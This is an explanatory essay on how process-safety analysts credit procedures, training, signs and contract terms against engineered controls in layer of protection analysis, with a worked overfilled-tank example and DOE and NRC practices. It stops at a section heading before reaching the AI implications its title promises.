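# How Much Credit Procedures and Usage Rules Earn in Process-Safety Risk Assessment, and What This Implies for AI

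## How process safety ranks controls and counts risk reduction

Process safety is the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that process hazardous materials, such as refineries and chemical works. Its analysts judge how much each safeguard lowers the risk of an accident. Some safeguards are engineered controls, meaning equipment or software that performs its safety function without anyone choosing to comply, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel rises too high. Others are administrative controls, also known as procedural controls, which work only if people follow a rule. These include operating procedures, work permits, training requirements, warning signs and contract terms. In a risk calculation, a relief valve commonly lowers the estimated accident frequency by a factor of a hundred, while a training programme on its own usually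 doesn't lower it at all.

### Accidents too rare to count

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, defines process hazards as those that arise from the processing a plant does. These are escapes of toxic substances, or releases of flammable material that may burn or explode, and they can kill many people at once. Personal safety hazards, such as falls, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, cause most injuries and deaths, so a plant's injury statistics mainly reflect how well it manages personal safety. Hopkins notes that Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries while it managed its major hazards quite poorly. Nobody in aviation would treat an airline's rate of staff injuries as evidence about air safety.

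After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, an independent panel found that BP had made that mistake by relying mainly on injury rates to measure process safety, as the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2014) recounts. The center is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and publishes much of the guidance in this field.

Counting major accidents does not work well either, because there are too few of them. Hopkins asks whether enough events occur in a given period to speak of a rate. An industry has enough deaths for a fatality rate, but a single site may go many years without one, and one explosion after a long quiet period does not show that the site has become less safe.

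Even accident data pooled from many facilities can fail to show whether a safety measure works. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a process safety rule and projected that it would cut risk by 80 percent in its sixth to tenth years. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) reports no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries from 1995 to 1999, based on accident reports from a related Environmental Protection Agency programme covering about 15,000 facilities. The paper's hypothesis is that many firms never put effective safety management systems in place, but the same figures also fit the hypothesis that such systems do little to prevent major accidents. One plant's accident history, with far less data, will not show whether a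 particular sign or level switch works.

Analysts therefore use indirect methods. They rank types of control by reasoning about how each type fails, and they break a possible accident into individual failures that happen often enough for someone to have measured their rates.

### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures in order of preference, from removing a hazard down to procedures and protective equipment. It began in industrial hygiene, where it was applied to dusts and vapours. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), traces it to the commentary on a 1938 American standard for protective equipment. The commentary gave the example of granite cutting, where it is better to draw off the dust with an exhaust system than to let it spread and give the worker a mask. A 1947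 textbook described respirators as a last line of defence. The 1959 revision of the standard moved the idea from the commentary into the text, and a separate 1969 standard for respirators made preventing air contamination the primary objective. OSHA copied this language into federal rules in 1971. The National Safety Council's manual gave a similar list for injuries: eliminate the hazard, guard it at its source, train people to avoid it, and give them protective equipment.

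The current American version, the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels, in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. NIOSH uses this order because the first three control exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas the last two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

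OTA likewise argues that engineering controls work continuously without supervision, and that instruments can measure the protection they give. It is much harder to know how people usually use respirators, since they tend to use them properly while someone is watching. OTA reports one estimate that hearing protectors reduce noise about a third as much in real workplaces as in the laboratory. It also reports that OSHA inspectors cited faults in the employer's respirator programme in 40 to 70 percent of inspections that found workers overexposed to air contaminants.

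These figures are for protective equipment, at the bottom of the list. They apply to procedures only by analogy, in that both depend on what people do when nobody is checking. OSHA has not always ranked procedures below engineering controls. Its noise and air contaminant standards accept either administrative or engineering controls, with protective equipment as the fallback. Engineering controls also fail, as when a ventilation system's fan stops.

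Lower-ranked controls tend to be cheaper. When OSHA reconsidered its lead standard, it estimated that a group of industries would spend nearly $130 million a year on compliance if it required engineering controls, and about $78 million if it allowed respirators. Employers therefore had a financial reason to argue that respirators protected people just as well.

Chemical engineers use a different set of levels. In 1978 Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI set out inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard from a process where possible instead of adding systems to manage it. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, lists the industry's four categories of controls (inherent, passive, active and procedural) and credits them to a 1996 CCPS publication.

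A storage tank full of flammable liquid can illustrate all four types of measure. An inherent measure would replace the liquid with one that does not burn, or keep so little of it on site that a spill could do no serious damage. A passive measure, such as a wall around the tank to contain a spill, works without sensors or moving parts. An active measure detects an unsafe condition and acts on it. Hendershot's example is a high-level switch that shuts the feed valve and stops the transfer pump before the tank overflows. A procedural measure would instruct the operator to watch the level and stop the transfer at a certain mark.

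Passive and active measures are mostly engineered controls, as defined above. Alarms are harder to place because Hendershot classes them as active, even though an alarm that only alerts an operator prevents nothing until the operator responds.

Hendershot says that inherent controls are "usually (but not always)" the most reliable and robust, and procedural controls the least. California's refinery rule, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, puts this order into law without the qualification. It ranks measures from most to least effective, with two grades of inherent safety at the top and procedural protection layers at the bottom. A draft amendment, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, gives the same ranking and adds that procedural safeguards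 "are considered to be least effective". The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, had recommended in *Chevron Refinery Fire* that California make refiners analyse all their major hazards and safeguards using the hierarchy of controls.

A ranking helps an engineer choose between two controls, but not determine whether the controls already on a tank are enough. The California rule requires a quantitative or semi-quantitative method for that and names one, layer of protection analysis.

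### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the frequency of a starting event by the failure probabilities of the safeguards against it. Several companies developed their own versions during the 1990s. Their engineers discussed the results at a Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) conference in October 1997, and CCPS published the first LOPA textbook in 2001.

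*Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), written in part by two of that book's principal authors, describes the early motive for LOPA. Some early standards would have required an automatic shutdown system of a fixed minimum reliability for any accident of a given severity, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. Companies wanted a way to show that those safeguards were sufficient. LOPA's main use today is similar. It helps companies decide whether a plant needs an automatic trip (a system that detects a dangerous condition and shuts the process down) and how reliable the trip must be. Some of the originators expected analysts to apply LOPA to 1 to 5 percent of the accident scenarios that a hazard review identifies. Many companies now apply it far more widely, and Bridges and colleagues think the industry has probably carried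 out several million LOPAs.

The steps, following the list that CCPS gives, are these:

1. Choose one scenario, meaning one cause paired with one consequence, and judge how severe the consequence would be.
2. Identify the initiating event, which is the failure or error that starts the scenario, and state its frequency per year.
3. Identify the independent protection layers (IPLs). An IPL is a safeguard that can stop the scenario alone, does not share failures with the initiating event or with other layers, and can be tested and audited.
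4. Give each layer a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands.
5. Multiply, and compare the result with the highest frequency the company is willing to tolerate for an accident of that severity. If the result is too high, add a layer or improve one.

In symbols,

f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

where f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, the PFDs belong to the n layers, and f is the frequency with which the accident gets past all of them. Some analyses also multiply by the chance of ignition or of someone being nearby. The credit for a layer is the factor by which it lowers the calculated frequency, so it is one divided by the PFD: a PFD of 0.1 earns a credit of ten.

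After an initiating event, the layers act in turn. Any layer that works stops the sequence, so the accident happens only if every layer fails. Multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities gives the correct chance of this only if the failures are independent. Suppose two layers, each with a PFD of 0.1, rely on the same sensor, and that sensor causes all their failures. Multiplying gives 0.01, but the true chance that both fail is 0.1, because whenever one fails the other does too.

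Analysts often take PFDs from standard lists. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from an engineering firm, gives typical values:

| Layer | PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 |
| Automatic trip, lowest grade (SIL 1) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Spring-loaded relief valve, clean service | 0.01 | 100 |
| Automatic trip, middle grade (SIL 2) | 0.01 | 100 |
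| Automatic trip, high grade (SIL 3) | 0.001 | 1,000 |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, the scale on which engineers grade automatic trips. The credits in the table roughly follow the hierarchy of controls. The largest all go to equipment, but a person who responds to an alarm gets as much credit as the lowest grade of trip. The values are all powers of ten because LOPA aims only at an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bridges and colleagues complain that users pick values from lists like this one without checking that their own equipment and people achieve them.

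### A worked example: the overfilled tank

Suppose a tank receives flammable liquid through a pipeline, and an automatic control loop measures the level and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. In the scenario being assessed, this loop fails during a transfer, the tank overflows, the liquid ignites and one person dies. Kenexis gives 0.1 a year, or once in ten years, as the typical frequency at which a control loop fails, and 0.00001 a year as the highest frequency a company should tolerate for an accident that kills one person.

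Two layers of protection can prevent an overflow after the loop fails. A separate level sensor sounds an alarm in the control room, where an operator has time to stop the transfer. If the level keeps rising, a middle-grade automatic trip with its own sensor closes a second valve.

| Element | Value | Accident frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails (initiating event) | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
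| Alarm with operator response | PFD 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip | PFD 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Target | | 0.00001 |

The calculated frequency is 0.0001 a year, or once in ten thousand years, which is ten times the target. The size of the shortfall depends on the consequence chosen at the start. For an accident that kills several people, Kenexis sets the target at 0.000001 a year, and the calculated frequency would be a hundred times too high. That choice is easy to get wrong. At Buncefield in England, the overfilling of a petrol tank set off a series of explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks. Before that accident, according to Bridges and colleagues, most analysts would have predicted no more than a pool of burning liquid inside the wall around the tank.

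If the consequence is one death, the company must reduce the risk by another factor of ten. It could replace the trip with a high-grade one with a PFD of 0.001, or add another device, independent of everything else, with a PFD of 0.1. Either would cost money to buy, and to test and maintain for as long as the tank is in use.

The analyst could meet the target more cheaply by adding a row to the table, "procedures and training, PFD 0.1", which lowers the calculated frequency to 0.00001 a year. But the control loop, operator, alarm and trip at the tank haven't changed, so if the other figures were right, the accident frequency is still 0.0001 a year.

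The operators' procedures and training mattered, but the calculation had already counted them. Kenexis requires procedures and training for alarm response before the operator can be given a PFD of 0.1, so the new row counts them again. A better procedure might make the control loop fail less often or the operator respond more reliably, and an analyst with evidence could adjust those figures. But a separate row at 0.1 means that when the loop, the operator and the trip have all failed, something else stops the overflow nine times in ten, and nobody at the plant could identify what that is. Kenexis also rules out the row in its slides, which tell analysts not to use training as a protection layer and not to take credit for the operator more than once.

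## Deciding whether a procedure counts as a protection layer

The "procedures and training, PFD 0.1" row added for the tank counted the operator's alarm response a second time. An analyst should normally reject such a row before assigning it a number, by checking whether the measure is an independent protection layer.

### The tests

Companies word the tests differently. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from a consultancy, requires a safeguard to be effective, independent and auditable at a minimum. It also lists further attributes that CCPS proposes, such as protection against unauthorised changes. A common version has four tests:

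- **Specific.** Someone designed the measure to prevent or limit the accident in this scenario.
- **Independent.** The measure works whatever started the scenario, and whether or not the other layers have failed.
- **Dependable.** Evidence supports the PFD that the analyst claims, and the measure lowers the risk at least tenfold.
- **Auditable.** Someone can check periodically that the measure still works and still achieves that PFD.

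A measure has to pass all four, and whether it does can change from one scenario to the next. Primatech gives the example of an operator whose error starts the scenario. A layer that needs the same operator to correct the problem is not independent of that error, though it might be independent of a pump failure. Bridges and colleagues are stricter. They don't let an analyst use any work group, such as an operations shift, more than once in a scenario, so a second operator on the same shift doesn't count as a second layer.

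### Four candidates at the tank

Suppose the tank's level control loop has failed during a transfer, and the analyst has already credited the operator's response to the alarm and the automatic trip. The plant proposes four more measures: its normal transfer procedure, its operator training programme, a sign at the inlet valve giving the maximum level, and a contract term in which the pipeline company agrees not to deliver more than the tank can hold.

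| Candidate | Specific | Independent | Dependable | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operating procedure | No | No | No evidence | In part |
| Training programme | No | No | No evidence | Attendance only |
| Warning sign | Yes | No | No | Presence only |
| Contract term | Yes | Possibly | No evidence | If the plant has access |

The normal procedure is not specific enough to count as a protection layer, because it covers the whole job of lining up valves, starting the transfer and finishing it, and wasn't written to stop an overflow after the control loop has failed. The plant could add a step aimed at this accident, such as an hourly reading from a separate gauge. But that step would not be independent, because the operators taking the reading would belong to the same shift that the analyst has already credited with answering the alarm.

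Training also fails the specificity requirement, because a training programme does nothing during a transfer; the operator acts, and the calculation already includes that operator. An auditor can confirm that everyone attended the course, but can't tell from attendance records how likely they are to fail to stop an overflow.

The sign is specific, since it gives the limit for this tank. It fails on independence because the person who reads it is again the operator on shift. Judging by Bridges and colleagues' figures for a similar measure, it would also have trouble with dependability. Plants often have a block valve next to a relief valve and use a seal and a tag to keep it open. Several companies found a probability of 0.01 to 0.04 that the block valve was closed by mistake with the tag in place. The relief valves had PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02.

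These figures don't show how many valves would have been closed without the tags, so the tags may well have helped. But the error rate was high enough that the committee writing a 2015 CCPS guide set the PFD of a relief valve with such block valves at 0.1. A site can claim a lower PFD if independent audits show an error rate below 0.005, or if it installs something more reliable, such as position switches that prevent startup while the valve is closed.

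The contract term comes closest to qualifying as a protection layer. It is specific to overfilling, and the people who must comply work for another company, so they may be independent of both the failed loop and the plant's own shift. It fails on dependability because a signed contract doesn't show how often the pipeline company delivers too much, and a penalty for breach would be payable only after the tank had overflowed. The term can be audited only if the plant may inspect the pipeline company's records and watch its tests.

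### The textbook's list of exclusions

The 2001 LOPA textbook lists safeguards that analysts should not usually count as layers. In summary:

| Safeguard | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Training and certification | May affect the PFD of an operator's action, but is not a layer by itself |
| Procedures | Same reason as for training |
| Normal testing and inspection | The analysis already assumes them, and they affect the PFD of other layers |
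| Maintenance | Same reason as for testing |
| Communications | The analysis assumes that they are adequate |
| Signs | People may misunderstand, overlook or ignore them |
| Fire protection | Usually acts after the accident, and the fire or explosion may disable it |
| Information that is available and understood | A basic requirement of any site |

Most of these exclusions prevent the kind of double counting seen in the extra row at the tank. An analyst who gives a relief valve a PFD of 0.01, for instance, has already assumed that somebody inspects it. Fire protection differs from the others because it is mostly equipment. The textbook excludes it because it acts late, but allows credit if a company can show that it meets the requirements for a particular scenario.

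### Keeping a process in range, or bringing it back

OSHA staff reached a similar result by looking at when a measure acts. Lay, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Are Your Credits Worthy?*, start from two CCPS definitions. A control keeps a process within its normal operating range. A safeguard interrupts the chain of events after something has gone wrong, or limits the damage. ("Control" has a narrower meaning here than in "administrative control".)

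Normal operating procedures and training describe what operators do to keep a process in range. Lay and colleagues therefore class them as controls, and write that teams reviewing hazards should never cite them as safeguards. For the same reason, they class the ordinary process control system and the programme that keeps equipment in working order as controls.

Emergency procedures are different because operators use them once the process is out of control. A team can credit them, along with the training for them, if it verifies four things:

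1. The procedure matches what operators actually do.
2. Operators are able to carry it out.
3. They have had proper training on it.
4. The site has a system for keeping it up to date.

It is easy to underrate the need to check that operators can carry out the procedure. Lay and colleagues describe a refinery that took credit for using isolation valves to contain a hydrocarbon release. To close one valve, an operator had to climb three 15-foot ladders and walk across a hot pipe. The review team would have noticed this on a walk through the plant.

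Tests can also give false assurance. At a site that unloaded chlorine from railcars, operators tested the emergency shutoff valves every day by pushing the button, but never checked that the valves closed. When a hose failed, the valves stayed open because corrosion products had built up inside them. Similarly, a drill in which an operator only recites the correct response doesn't show that the operator can carry it out. Bridges and colleagues insist that a human action must be validated and documented to count as a protection layer, yet they report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

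### Detect, decide and act

Bow-tie diagrams give another way to distinguish procedures from barriers. The centre of the diagram shows the moment when people lose control of a hazard, such as when petrol escapes from a tank. Threats that could cause this are on the left, its consequences are on the right, and barriers sit on the lines between them.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) describes guidance that CCPS wrote with the Energy Institute, a professional body in London. Johnson and colleagues complain that people put everything connected with the hazard on the bow tie diagram. One drilling contractor's diagram for controlling a well had 20 barriers for prevention and 32 for limiting the damage, and managers who see numbers like these can come to believe that an accident cannot happen. If analysts require every barrier to be effective, independent and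 auditable, usually only one to five remain on the line from a threat.

The guidance adds that an active barrier, which has to respond to a problem, needs a part that detects the problem, a part that decides what to do and a part that acts. (A passive barrier, such as the wall around a tank, does not.) At the overfilled tank, the sensor and alarm detect the high level, the operator decides to stop the transfer, and the operator and a valve stop it. A training programme does none of these things during an overflow. Johnson and colleagues also rule out contractor management, audits and maintenance programmes. An emergency shutdown valve listed by itself does not count either, because it needs a sensor and some logic to trigger it.

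Training still has a place on the diagram, as a degradation control, meaning a measure that keeps a barrier in working order but does not itself stop an accident. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, show how this works for a tank like the one at Buncefield. The barrier is the alarm with operator response. One way it can degrade is that operators respond wrongly, and four measures guard against that:

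- a display on which the alarm is easy to identify
- a defined response
- checks that operators are fit for work
- efforts to keep operators aware of why the barrier matters

Further diagrams can show how each of these measures might itself fail, for instance when supervisors have too little time to supervise.

Manton and colleagues call these supporting measures "safeguards", but Lay and colleagues reserve that word for measures that do interrupt an accident. The two papers still agree about training. The CCPS guidance later changed the term for supporting measures to "degradation control". Norway's offshore industry defines barriers more broadly and includes operational and organisational elements as parts of them.

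Both papers treat people as important. In Manton and colleagues' example, operators contribute far more to preventing the overflow than to causing it. But the diagram includes credit for that contribution only once, in the barrier where the operator acts.

### Procedures with the standing of safety equipment

At the US Department of Energy's (DOE) nuclear weapons sites, equipment cannot perform every safety function. For example, the amount of plutonium in a storage building depends on what people bring into it, and normally no device can limit that. In such cases, DOE allows its contractors to rely on a rule and gives that rule the same status as safety equipment.

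This practice goes back to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Requirements for the Design, Implementation, and Maintenance of Administrative Controls* (2002). The board, which oversees safety at these sites, had found contractors using administrative controls for important safety functions with less care than they gave equipment. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the safety analysis limited combustible material near some process tanks to the equivalent of 400 pounds of wood, but the procedure for controlling combustibles did not cover that area. A review found that the area might contain as much as 5,670 pounds, enough for a fire that would boil off the contents of the tanks.

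At the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, one wing of a building relied on 21 administrative controls to protect it from fire. The board found significant lapses in compliance and no periodic review of whether the controls still worked. A fire suppression system could have replaced many of these controls.

The board nevertheless accepted that administrative controls are sometimes appropriate, even against accidents that could harm the public. At Savannah River, the contractor had replaced the failed limit on combustibles with another administrative control, a cap on the plutonium concentration in the tanks. The board asked DOE to require the same rigour for important administrative controls as for engineered controls of similar importance, including periodic checks that the control still worked and a root-cause analysis whenever it failed.

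DOE responded in 2003 by creating a new category, the specific administrative control, and the current rules are in its *Specific Administrative Controls* (2016). A specific administrative control prevents or limits an accident in the safety analysis, and performs a function that would qualify equipment as "safety class" or "safety significant". Safety-class equipment protects the public, and safety-significant equipment makes a major contribution to protecting workers or to defence in depth.

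A contractor should use such a control only if adequate engineered controls are not readily available. The contractor must explain which engineered options it considered and why it rejected them. At an existing facility, it may take the cost of new equipment into account. A whole programme, such as fire protection, cannot qualify because its description does not provide a specific safety function, but a single limit within the programme can.

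DOE's example is a waste store with a limit on the radioactivity of its total contents and another for each drum. If workers find a drum over the limit, they have one hour to stop moving containers within 10 feet of it, and three weeks to remove it or bring it within the limit. The rule limits a quantity that someone can measure and sets a required response when the measurement is too high.

The contractor then has to show that people can do what the rule requires. For instance, if operators must find and isolate a leak, the contractor needs flow calculations to show how much time they have. It also has to consider heat, noise, protective clothing and the chance to recover from a mistake. People who did not help write the control should test it through dry runs or exercises.

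Once the control is in use, a second qualified person should verify the work. Any instrument the operator depends on normally receives the same safety classification as the control. Contractors must report violations to DOE and investigate them, and DOE warns that naming human error as the cause gives little information about how to prevent the next violation. The standard lists training and warning signs as ways to reduce human error in carrying out the control.

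DOE's classification reflects how much depends on the control and how carefully the contractor must maintain it. It does not make the control as reliable as equipment, and DOE still ranks administrative controls below every kind of engineered control. The board's cases show what happened when sites neglected such controls, but they include no failure rate for well-maintained ones, so an analyst using LOPA would still need a PFD. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a DOE site, allows an administrative control to be an independent protection layer, provided its failure does not cause another credited layer to fail.

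### How the NRC scores administrative controls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants that make nuclear fuel, lets them rely on either equipment or human actions for safety. Its guidance for staff who review licence applications gives an example of an acceptable method for scoring both (NRC, 2015). On the method's simplest scale, a single trained operator with adequate time to respond scores 1, an active device 2, and a passive device 3. An active device with a trained operator as backup also scores 3, and two independent, redundant engineered controls score 4.

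A more detailed table gives ranges for the PFD:

| Type of control | PFD |
|---|---|
| Administrative control, in response to a rare unplanned event | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| Administrative control, for routine planned operations | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Single active engineered control | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Single passive engineered control, or an active one with high availability | 0.001 to 0.0001 |

The table gives a routine administrative control as much credit as a single active device, and up to ten times more than a response to a rare event. Lay and colleagues seem to disagree, since they credit emergency procedures and exclude normal ones, but the two sources probably mean different things by a routine procedure. In an example from NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology*, an earlier annex to the guidance, an operator samples a solution before transferring it to a tank whose shape could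 allow a nuclear chain reaction. The sampling is routine, but it is meant to catch a specific dangerous condition before the transfer. Lay and colleagues object to hazard reviews that list "operating procedures" without identifying any such action.

Routine tasks also give people many chances to fail. If sampling has a PFD of 0.01, it will fail about once in ten years at a plant that processes 10 batches a year, and about once a year at a plant that processes 100. An analyst who read the 0.01 as a yearly frequency would understate the failure rate at the second plant by a factor of 100.

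The NRC gives less credit to a control that has to hold all the time. It expects a single administrative control of this kind to fail once every one to three years, and a single active device to fail only a few times in the life of the facility. An administrative control with redundancy or a large safety margin can match the active device's failure rate.

In the NRC's example of a machine that blends uranium powder, a posted notice bans water from the area because water reaching spilled powder could start a chain reaction. The NRC scores the notice only as part of a set that also includes double-walled piping, floor drains, a sound roof and two sample measurements by two people.

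The NRC treats these scores as rough and prefers evidence from the plant's own experience. It also says that no control, engineered or administrative, should receive a PFD below 0.1 unless the plant's auditing and management of changes are of high quality. According to the earlier annex, poor management of changes can easily defeat even a passive device. So although these programmes don't qualify as separate layers, other controls need them to earn larger credits.

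### From a rule to a creditable action

To earn credit under these schemes, a procedure must specify an action that an identifiable person takes in response to something they can observe, with enough time left to stop a particular accident. That person must not already appear in the scenario, and the site needs evidence of how often the action succeeds.

The contract term at the tank could be the basis for such an action. Suppose the pipeline company's dispatcher, in another town, measures the delivery on a separate flow meter and must stop the pumps if the delivery exceeds the agreed volume. If tests supported a PFD of 0.1 for this response, the calculated accident frequency would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 a year, which meets the target.

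The analyst would still have to ask where the agreed volume came from. If the plant calculated the tank's free space from the level sensor in the failed control loop, a faulty reading could both disable the loop and mislead the dispatcher. The plant would need to use a different gauge, and the analyst would need access to the pipeline company's test records before giving the dispatcher any credit.

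## Finding where a procedure enters the calculation

A procedure that fails the tests for a protection layer can still lower the calculated accident frequency if it affects a figure already in the calculation. The analyst then has to find and adjust that figure, which may be the frequency of the initiating event, the probability of a condition that must hold for the accident to start, or the PFD of a piece of safety equipment.

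### Errors that start the accident

The scenario at the tank began with a failed control loop, but people can also overfill a tank. They may miscalculate the free space, send the liquid to the wrong tank or forget to stop the transfer. After Buncefield, British regulators and industry wrote guidance on such cases, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). It gives this formula:

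initiating event frequency = number of times a year people do the task × human error probability

The human error probability is the chance that a person fails at a task on one occasion. Analysts estimate it from handbooks, models or a site's own records. If operators do a task every week and get it wrong one time in a hundred, the error frequency is 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 a year.

Good procedures lower the error probability. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, estimate that people make three to five times as many errors without a checklist. If the 0.01 above depends on an enforced checklist, the frequency of 0.52 a year already includes the checklist's effect, and removing the checklist would raise it to between 1.6 and 2.6 a year. An analyst who also enters "checklist, PFD 0.1" as a layer counts the checklist twice and gets 0.052 a year, but the operators will still make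 the error about once every two years.

The 0.01 figure also includes the effect of training. Bridges and Clark assume that operators will certainly skip a step or do it substantially wrong if the written procedure omits it or their initial training does not emphasise it. Under the British guidance, a procedure's effect also enters the analysis "implicitly rather than explicitly", because a procedure cannot identify a hazard or perform an action.

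A second person's check can also lower the frequency, but only for errors that the checker could catch. Suppose an operator has to open a valve and a colleague then checks it. If the operator forgets the valve, perhaps nobody will ask for the check. If the operator opens the wrong valve and tells the colleague which one to look at, the colleague will confirm that it is open. The guidance allows no credit for checking in either case. It also treats operators' checks of their own work as part of their basic reliability, which the error probability already covers.

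Bridges and Clark give one site's records of 17 start-ups of four processes over six years. Operators made 7 errors in nearly a thousand steps, or 0.0071 per step, and 4 of those errors could have led to an accident. That is 0.17 such errors a year for each process, which Bridges and Clark round up to 1 a year for LOPA. Rounding this coarsely can hide a real improvement or exaggerate it. If a better procedure cut such errors from 0.9 to 0.2 a year, the LOPA figure would stay at 1, but a cut from 0.17 to 0.09 would lower it to 0.1.

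When errors are very frequent, reducing them may not change the accident frequency much. Suppose operators' errors require an automatic trip to act ten times a year, and technicians test the trip once a year. If its PFD is 0.01, multiplying the two gives 0.1 accidents a year, but Bridges and colleagues point out that this is too high. Errors occur about every five weeks, so if the trip breaks, the next error will probably come before the next test. The accident frequency is then roughly the rate at which the trip breaks. The average PFD is half that rate multiplied by the time between tests, so a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests means 0.02 failures a year. Halving the errors to five a year would leave the estimate at 0.02 accidents a year.

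For rarer errors, the initiating frequency matters as much as any protection layer. A tenfold rise in that frequency cancels the risk reduction from a layer with a PFD of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues complain that some companies treat their protection layers as critical but not the equipment and tasks that can start an accident.

### Conditions that must hold

An enabling condition is a state that must hold for the initiating event to lead to harm, and the analyst enters it as a probability. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston that is heated electrically to keep it from freezing. The heating loses power once a year, but the pipe can freeze only in freezing weather, which they put at one week a year. The analyst multiplies the one power loss a year by 1/52, or about 0.02, and gets 0.02 frozen pipes a year. The analyst must enter the week as a fraction of the year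 because a LOPA can contain only one frequency, and multiplying two would give a result in units of "per year squared".

The estimate is right only if power cuts are no more likely in freezing weather than at other times, but cold weather causes some of them. If it caused one power cut in ten, the pipe would freeze about 0.12 times a year, which is six times the estimate, and if it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze every year.

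The most common enabling condition is time at risk, the fraction of the year during which the accident is possible. Consider a reactor that needs cooling to prevent a runaway reaction, in which the heat of the reaction makes it go faster and faster. The danger exists only during a critical two hours of each eight-hour batch. Suppose the plant runs 100 batches a year and the cooling fails once in ten years. The critical phases take up 200 of the year's 8,760 hours:

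time at risk = (100 × 2) / 8,760 = 0.023

calculated frequency = 0.1 × 0.023 = 0.0023 a year

This calculation counts only cooling failures that begin during a critical phase. But a cooling water pump can stop, or someone can close a valve, while the reactor is idle. If nobody notices, the cooling will still be off when the next batch reaches its critical phase. Nearly every cooling failure then causes a runaway reaction, and the true frequency is close to 0.1 a year, more than 40 times the calculated figure.

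A procedure can justify using the time-at-risk factor if it makes operators confirm that the cooling works before each critical phase. Some plants have alarms for low pressure and high temperature in the cooling water. Bridges and colleagues say that the response procedures for these alarms should forbid operators from starting the critical phase. Other plants run a dummy batch first to test the controls and the cooling.

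The analyst still has to allow for errors in the check. If operators miss a cooling failure one time in ten, the accident frequency is about 0.012 a year. Cooling failures during the critical phase contribute 0.0023 of this, and earlier failures that operators missed contribute 0.0098. So the reliability of the check now matters more than the length of the critical phase.

The same mistake is easy to make at the tank, which can overflow only while it is filling. A level sensor that sticks while the tank is idle will still be stuck when the next transfer begins, so multiplying the control loop's failure rate by the fraction of the year spent on transfers would leave out failures that begin between transfers.

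Analysts should not apply time at risk to errors in the transfer itself either. If operators fill the tank every week and each transfer takes ten hours, the tank is filling for 6 percent of the year. Multiplying the 0.52 errors a year by 0.06 would give 0.03, which is too low. Operators can make these errors only during a transfer, and the 0.52 is already based on 52 transfers a year.

### Whether to use enabling conditions at all

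CCPS and the originators of LOPA agree on this arithmetic but give different advice. According to a summary of the CCPS book on enabling conditions from AIChE, the parent institute of CCPS, the factor is acceptable in two situations. In one, operators would notice the failure almost at once, as when a feed pump stops during continuous operation. In the other, the plant has systems that reliably find and correct hidden failures before the risky period begins. CCPS says most scenarios will have no enabling condition. It also cautions that time at risk may be inappropriate for rare, short operations that could cause severe harm. Averaging the risk over a year can make such an operation look safe even if the risk is very high while it lasts.

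Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, generally advise against using enabling conditions, except where a site can validate them in the field. Bridges and Dowell had recommended that CCPS not publish the book. After CCPS overruled them, Bridges joined the writing committee, where he mainly added warnings. One warning is that analysts should ask whether anyone will detect a failure that happens while the process is not at risk before the next risky phase begins.

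Their main objection is that plants test their protection layers and review changes to them, but seldom do either for enabling conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* accepts enabling conditions but raises a similar concern. The number of transfers a year and the share large enough to overflow the tank can both change with the business. Because no equipment has changed, the plant may not review the change, and the old figure may stay in the analysis.

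The originators' evidence comes from their consulting work. They have not yet found a company that truly manages changes to these conditions, and in a review for one large client they judged essentially every use of time at risk to be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust how companies use the factor, but it does not show that CCPS's rules are wrong. Leaving out a real enabling condition also overstates the risk, as Bridges and colleagues accept.

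They combine their advice with looser targets. For an accident that kills one person, they suggest a limit of 0.001 a year, a hundred times the Kenexis figure used for the tank. The tank, at 0.0001 a year, would meet that limit without changes. A company that stops using enabling conditions but keeps a strict target may have to buy more safety equipment.

Rules that keep people away from a hazard enter the calculation through a conditional modifier, a probability that applies after a release. For companies that include the probability that someone is nearby, Bridges and colleagues give a typical value of 0.1 for a remote area where people spend less than an hour a day. They raise it to 1 if operators have to go there in response to an alarm. At the tank, a rule against entering the area would lose its credit if the alarm procedure sent an operator there to close a valve by hand.

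### People inside an engineered layer

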